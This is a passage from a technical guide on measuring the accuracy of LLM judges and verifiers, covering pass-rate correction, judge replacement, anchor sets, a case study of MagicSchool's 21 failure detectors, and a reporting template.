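Setting λ to 1 gives the simple version, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. With very many verdicts, the best λ is approximately Jg(1 − g) / (p(1 − p)), so a less informative judge gets less weight. For the judge in the 70% example, this value is 0.84. The table shows the margins for 200 random labels and 10,000 verdicts when 70.6% of the outputs are good.

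| Method | Judge with 10% false accepts, 5% false rejects | Judge with 30% false accepts, 10% false rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.3 points | ±6.3 points |
| Corrected pass rate | ±4.1 points | ±8.3 points |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | ±3.5 points | ±5.0 points |

With the weaker judge, correcting the pass rate is worse than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which the correction does better. If the two error rates are equal, their result implies that J must be at least 0.71, and at exactly 0.71 the correction could help only for a generator with a 50% pass rate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbots, met the conditions for the comparisons they examined. GPT-4.1-mini did meet them on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

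The prediction-powered estimate has the smallest margins here, but it needs labels from a random sample of the outputs it describes. Suppose a team reuses an old labelled set in which half of the outputs are good. The better judge is 2.5 points too lenient on that set, so the simple version subtracts 2.5 points from 70% and gives 67.5% instead of 70.6%. The corrected pass rate avoids this bias because it corrects using only the two error rates, which can stay the same when the share of good outputs changes.

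The error rates often change too, especially with a new generator. When Fiedler used Mistral Large to judge answers to biology questions, J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 for Qwen2.5 7B's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse.

For example, suppose a team finds that its verifier accepts 10% of the old generator's bad answers and rejects 5% of its good ones. The old generator's pass rate is 70%, or 70.6% after correcting for these errors. Only 68% of the new generator's answers are good, but the verifier now accepts 20% of the bad ones and still rejects 5% of the good ones, so the measured pass rate is 71%. Correcting that with the old error rates gives 71.8%, which looks like a gain of 1.2 points when the true rate fell by 2.6.

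Fiedler therefore recommends estimating J for each model and reporting the difference with its confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a reason not to share error rates between models. One that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

### Replacing a judge

Before replacing a judge, a team should run the old and new judges on the same outputs for a while and keep using the old one's verdicts. People then need to label only the outputs on which the judges disagree, because the others can't affect which judge is more accurate. Suppose the judges disagree on 120 of 2,000 outputs, and the new one is right on 75 of those. The new judge is then more accurate by (75 − 45) / 2,000, or 1.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.1 points. Labeling the 120 outputs takes six hours, but the team won't find errors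 that both judges make.

For judges that give scores, Zhang and Yang propose a test that needs about 200 calls. Both versions score the same anchors, and the team checks for the three kinds of change described earlier, in this order:

1. Lost resolution: if more than half of the new judge's scores have the same value, or if it barely separates clean items from flawed ones, the team shouldn't deploy it.
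2. Changed order: if the two versions' rankings agree less than either version agrees with itself on a rerun, the team should rescore old items or keep the old judge.
3. Moved origin: if more than 10% of items cross the acceptance threshold, the team should recalibrate.

A yes-or-no judge often gives more than half of the items the same verdict, so J on the anchors is a better test of its resolution.

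Zhang and Yang chose these thresholds after seeing some of their data, then tested them on two further pairs of models. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, six of 48 anchors (12.5%) crossed the threshold, and the test result was to recalibrate. On a larger pool of proposals, 33% crossed it, and recalibration reduced that to 19%. The anchors had pointed to the right repair but greatly understated the change. With two versions of Gemma, the anchors overstated the change, showing 0.30 standard deviations compared with 0.11 in the pool. A team should therefore use fresh outputs to measure how far its scores will move.

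The overlap should include some outputs from older generators if the team still compares new results with old ones. The relevant measure is Singh and colleagues' BackCompatibility, which is the accuracy of a judge trained on new outputs minus the accuracy of a judge trained on old outputs, with both tested on old outputs. In *VERA*, Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) similarly test a periodically retrained judge on 2,634 earlier items and 894 later ones to see whether it has learned from new feedback without losing earlier abilities.

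### Refreshing the anchors

When a team replaces outdated anchors all at once, later agreement rates can't be compared directly with earlier ones. To link them, the team should run the same version of the judge on the old and new sets on the same day. Suppose the judge agrees with the labels on 91% of the old set and 87% of the new one, and a month later it agrees on 85% of the new set. Its agreement has fallen by two points. Comparing 85% with 91% would suggest a drop of six, but four of those points come from the new anchors being harder.

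With 200 anchors, a team might replace 40 each quarter, but never in the same week as a change to the judge. Each replacement adds a link to the chain of comparisons between old and new scores, and each link adds sampling error. If one link has a standard error of 1 point, four independent links together have a standard error of 2 points. Keeping perhaps 50 anchors permanently allows a direct but less precise comparison with the first measurement. The team should keep all anchors out of the judge's prompt and the generator's training data, because otherwise the scores would stop reflecting performance on other items.

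Frozen labels can also go out of date. Twice a year, people can relabel some of the old anchors without seeing the earlier labels. If the new labels differ from the old ones more often than graders normally disagree, the standard has probably shifted. Keeping both sets of labels lets the team report accuracy under both standards.

### MagicSchool's 21 evaluators

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses language-model judges to look for failures such as false claims, excessive praise and broken output. Each judge looks for one kind of failure, and analysts review what it flags. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed the analysts. When a vendor upgraded one judge model, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team had to investigate before it could rule out a real decline. A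 second judge reviewed 140,000 flagged failures from six months of evaluations and did not confirm 94% of them.

The team chose a judge model for each of 21 detectors and rewrote the rubrics to reserve failure for clear and serious cases. For most detectors, it also ran the judge several times and flagged an output only if every run failed it. It measured the results on 2,482 synthetic test cases.

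| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

To check that the detectors still worked after the changes, the team wrote 570 synthetic cases of severe failure, with 12 to 79 for each detector. All 21 detectors caught all their cases, whereas eight had missed some before the changes. A perfect score is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 73.5% for the detector with 12 cases and 95.4% for the one with 79.

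Requiring a unanimous panel could reduce detection of moderate failures much more than severe ones, and the severe cases can't show whether it did. If each of five runs independently detects a severe failure 99% of the time, all five will detect it 95% of the time. For a subtler failure that each run detects 80% of the time, all five will detect it only 33% of the time. Repeated runs of one judge tend to make the same mistakes, so the real loss is probably smaller, but Rohlfs and colleagues didn't measure it. They note that the rule would not suit a filter that has to block harmful messages immediately.

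The 48.9% is also an average over very different detectors. All 30 flags for malformed or truncated output were correct, while all 20 for incomplete answers were false alarms. (Those 20 are listed as correct in one table caption, but that would contradict the total of 43 correct flags.) The team had tuned the detectors on the same 2,482 cases, so precision may be lower on new ones. It also checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand, which makes the two precision figures less comparable. Another five detectors, for failures to follow instructions, still raised too many flags to be deployed and aren't among the 21.

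### A reporting template

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for training with automated verifiers. They ask researchers to report error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and to name the grader used for the final evaluation separately from the verifier used as the reward. The template below shortens their list and adds the noise floor, the anchors and the corrected pass rate. Its figures come from the worked examples.

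| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Model or software version, prompt, settings, parsing code, and share of outputs with no verdict |
| Final grader | The same details, if it differs from the verifier |
| Reference labels | Who supplied them, how many, how the team sampled the outputs, and how often graders disagreed |
| Error rates | False accepts 10.0% (±3.8), false rejects 5.0% (±1.1), J 0.85 (±0.04), with the date and the generator; repeat at the end of training |
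| Slices | Both error rates for each generator, topic and difficulty level, with the number of labels |
| Stability | Noise floor, change on the anchors since the last report, and any anchors replaced |
| Brittleness | List of edits, worst-case accuracy, and the same figure for identical copies |
| Attacks | Methods, number of attempts, and share that produced a false accept |
| Selection or training | Trusted score beside the verifier's score, at the best and final checkpoints, with the number of runs |
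| Pass rate | Observed 70.0%, corrected 70.6% (±1.5), with the method used |
| Triggers | Thresholds fixed in advance, which ones the results crossed, and what the team did |
| Release | Verdicts, labels and code, or the reason for withholding them |
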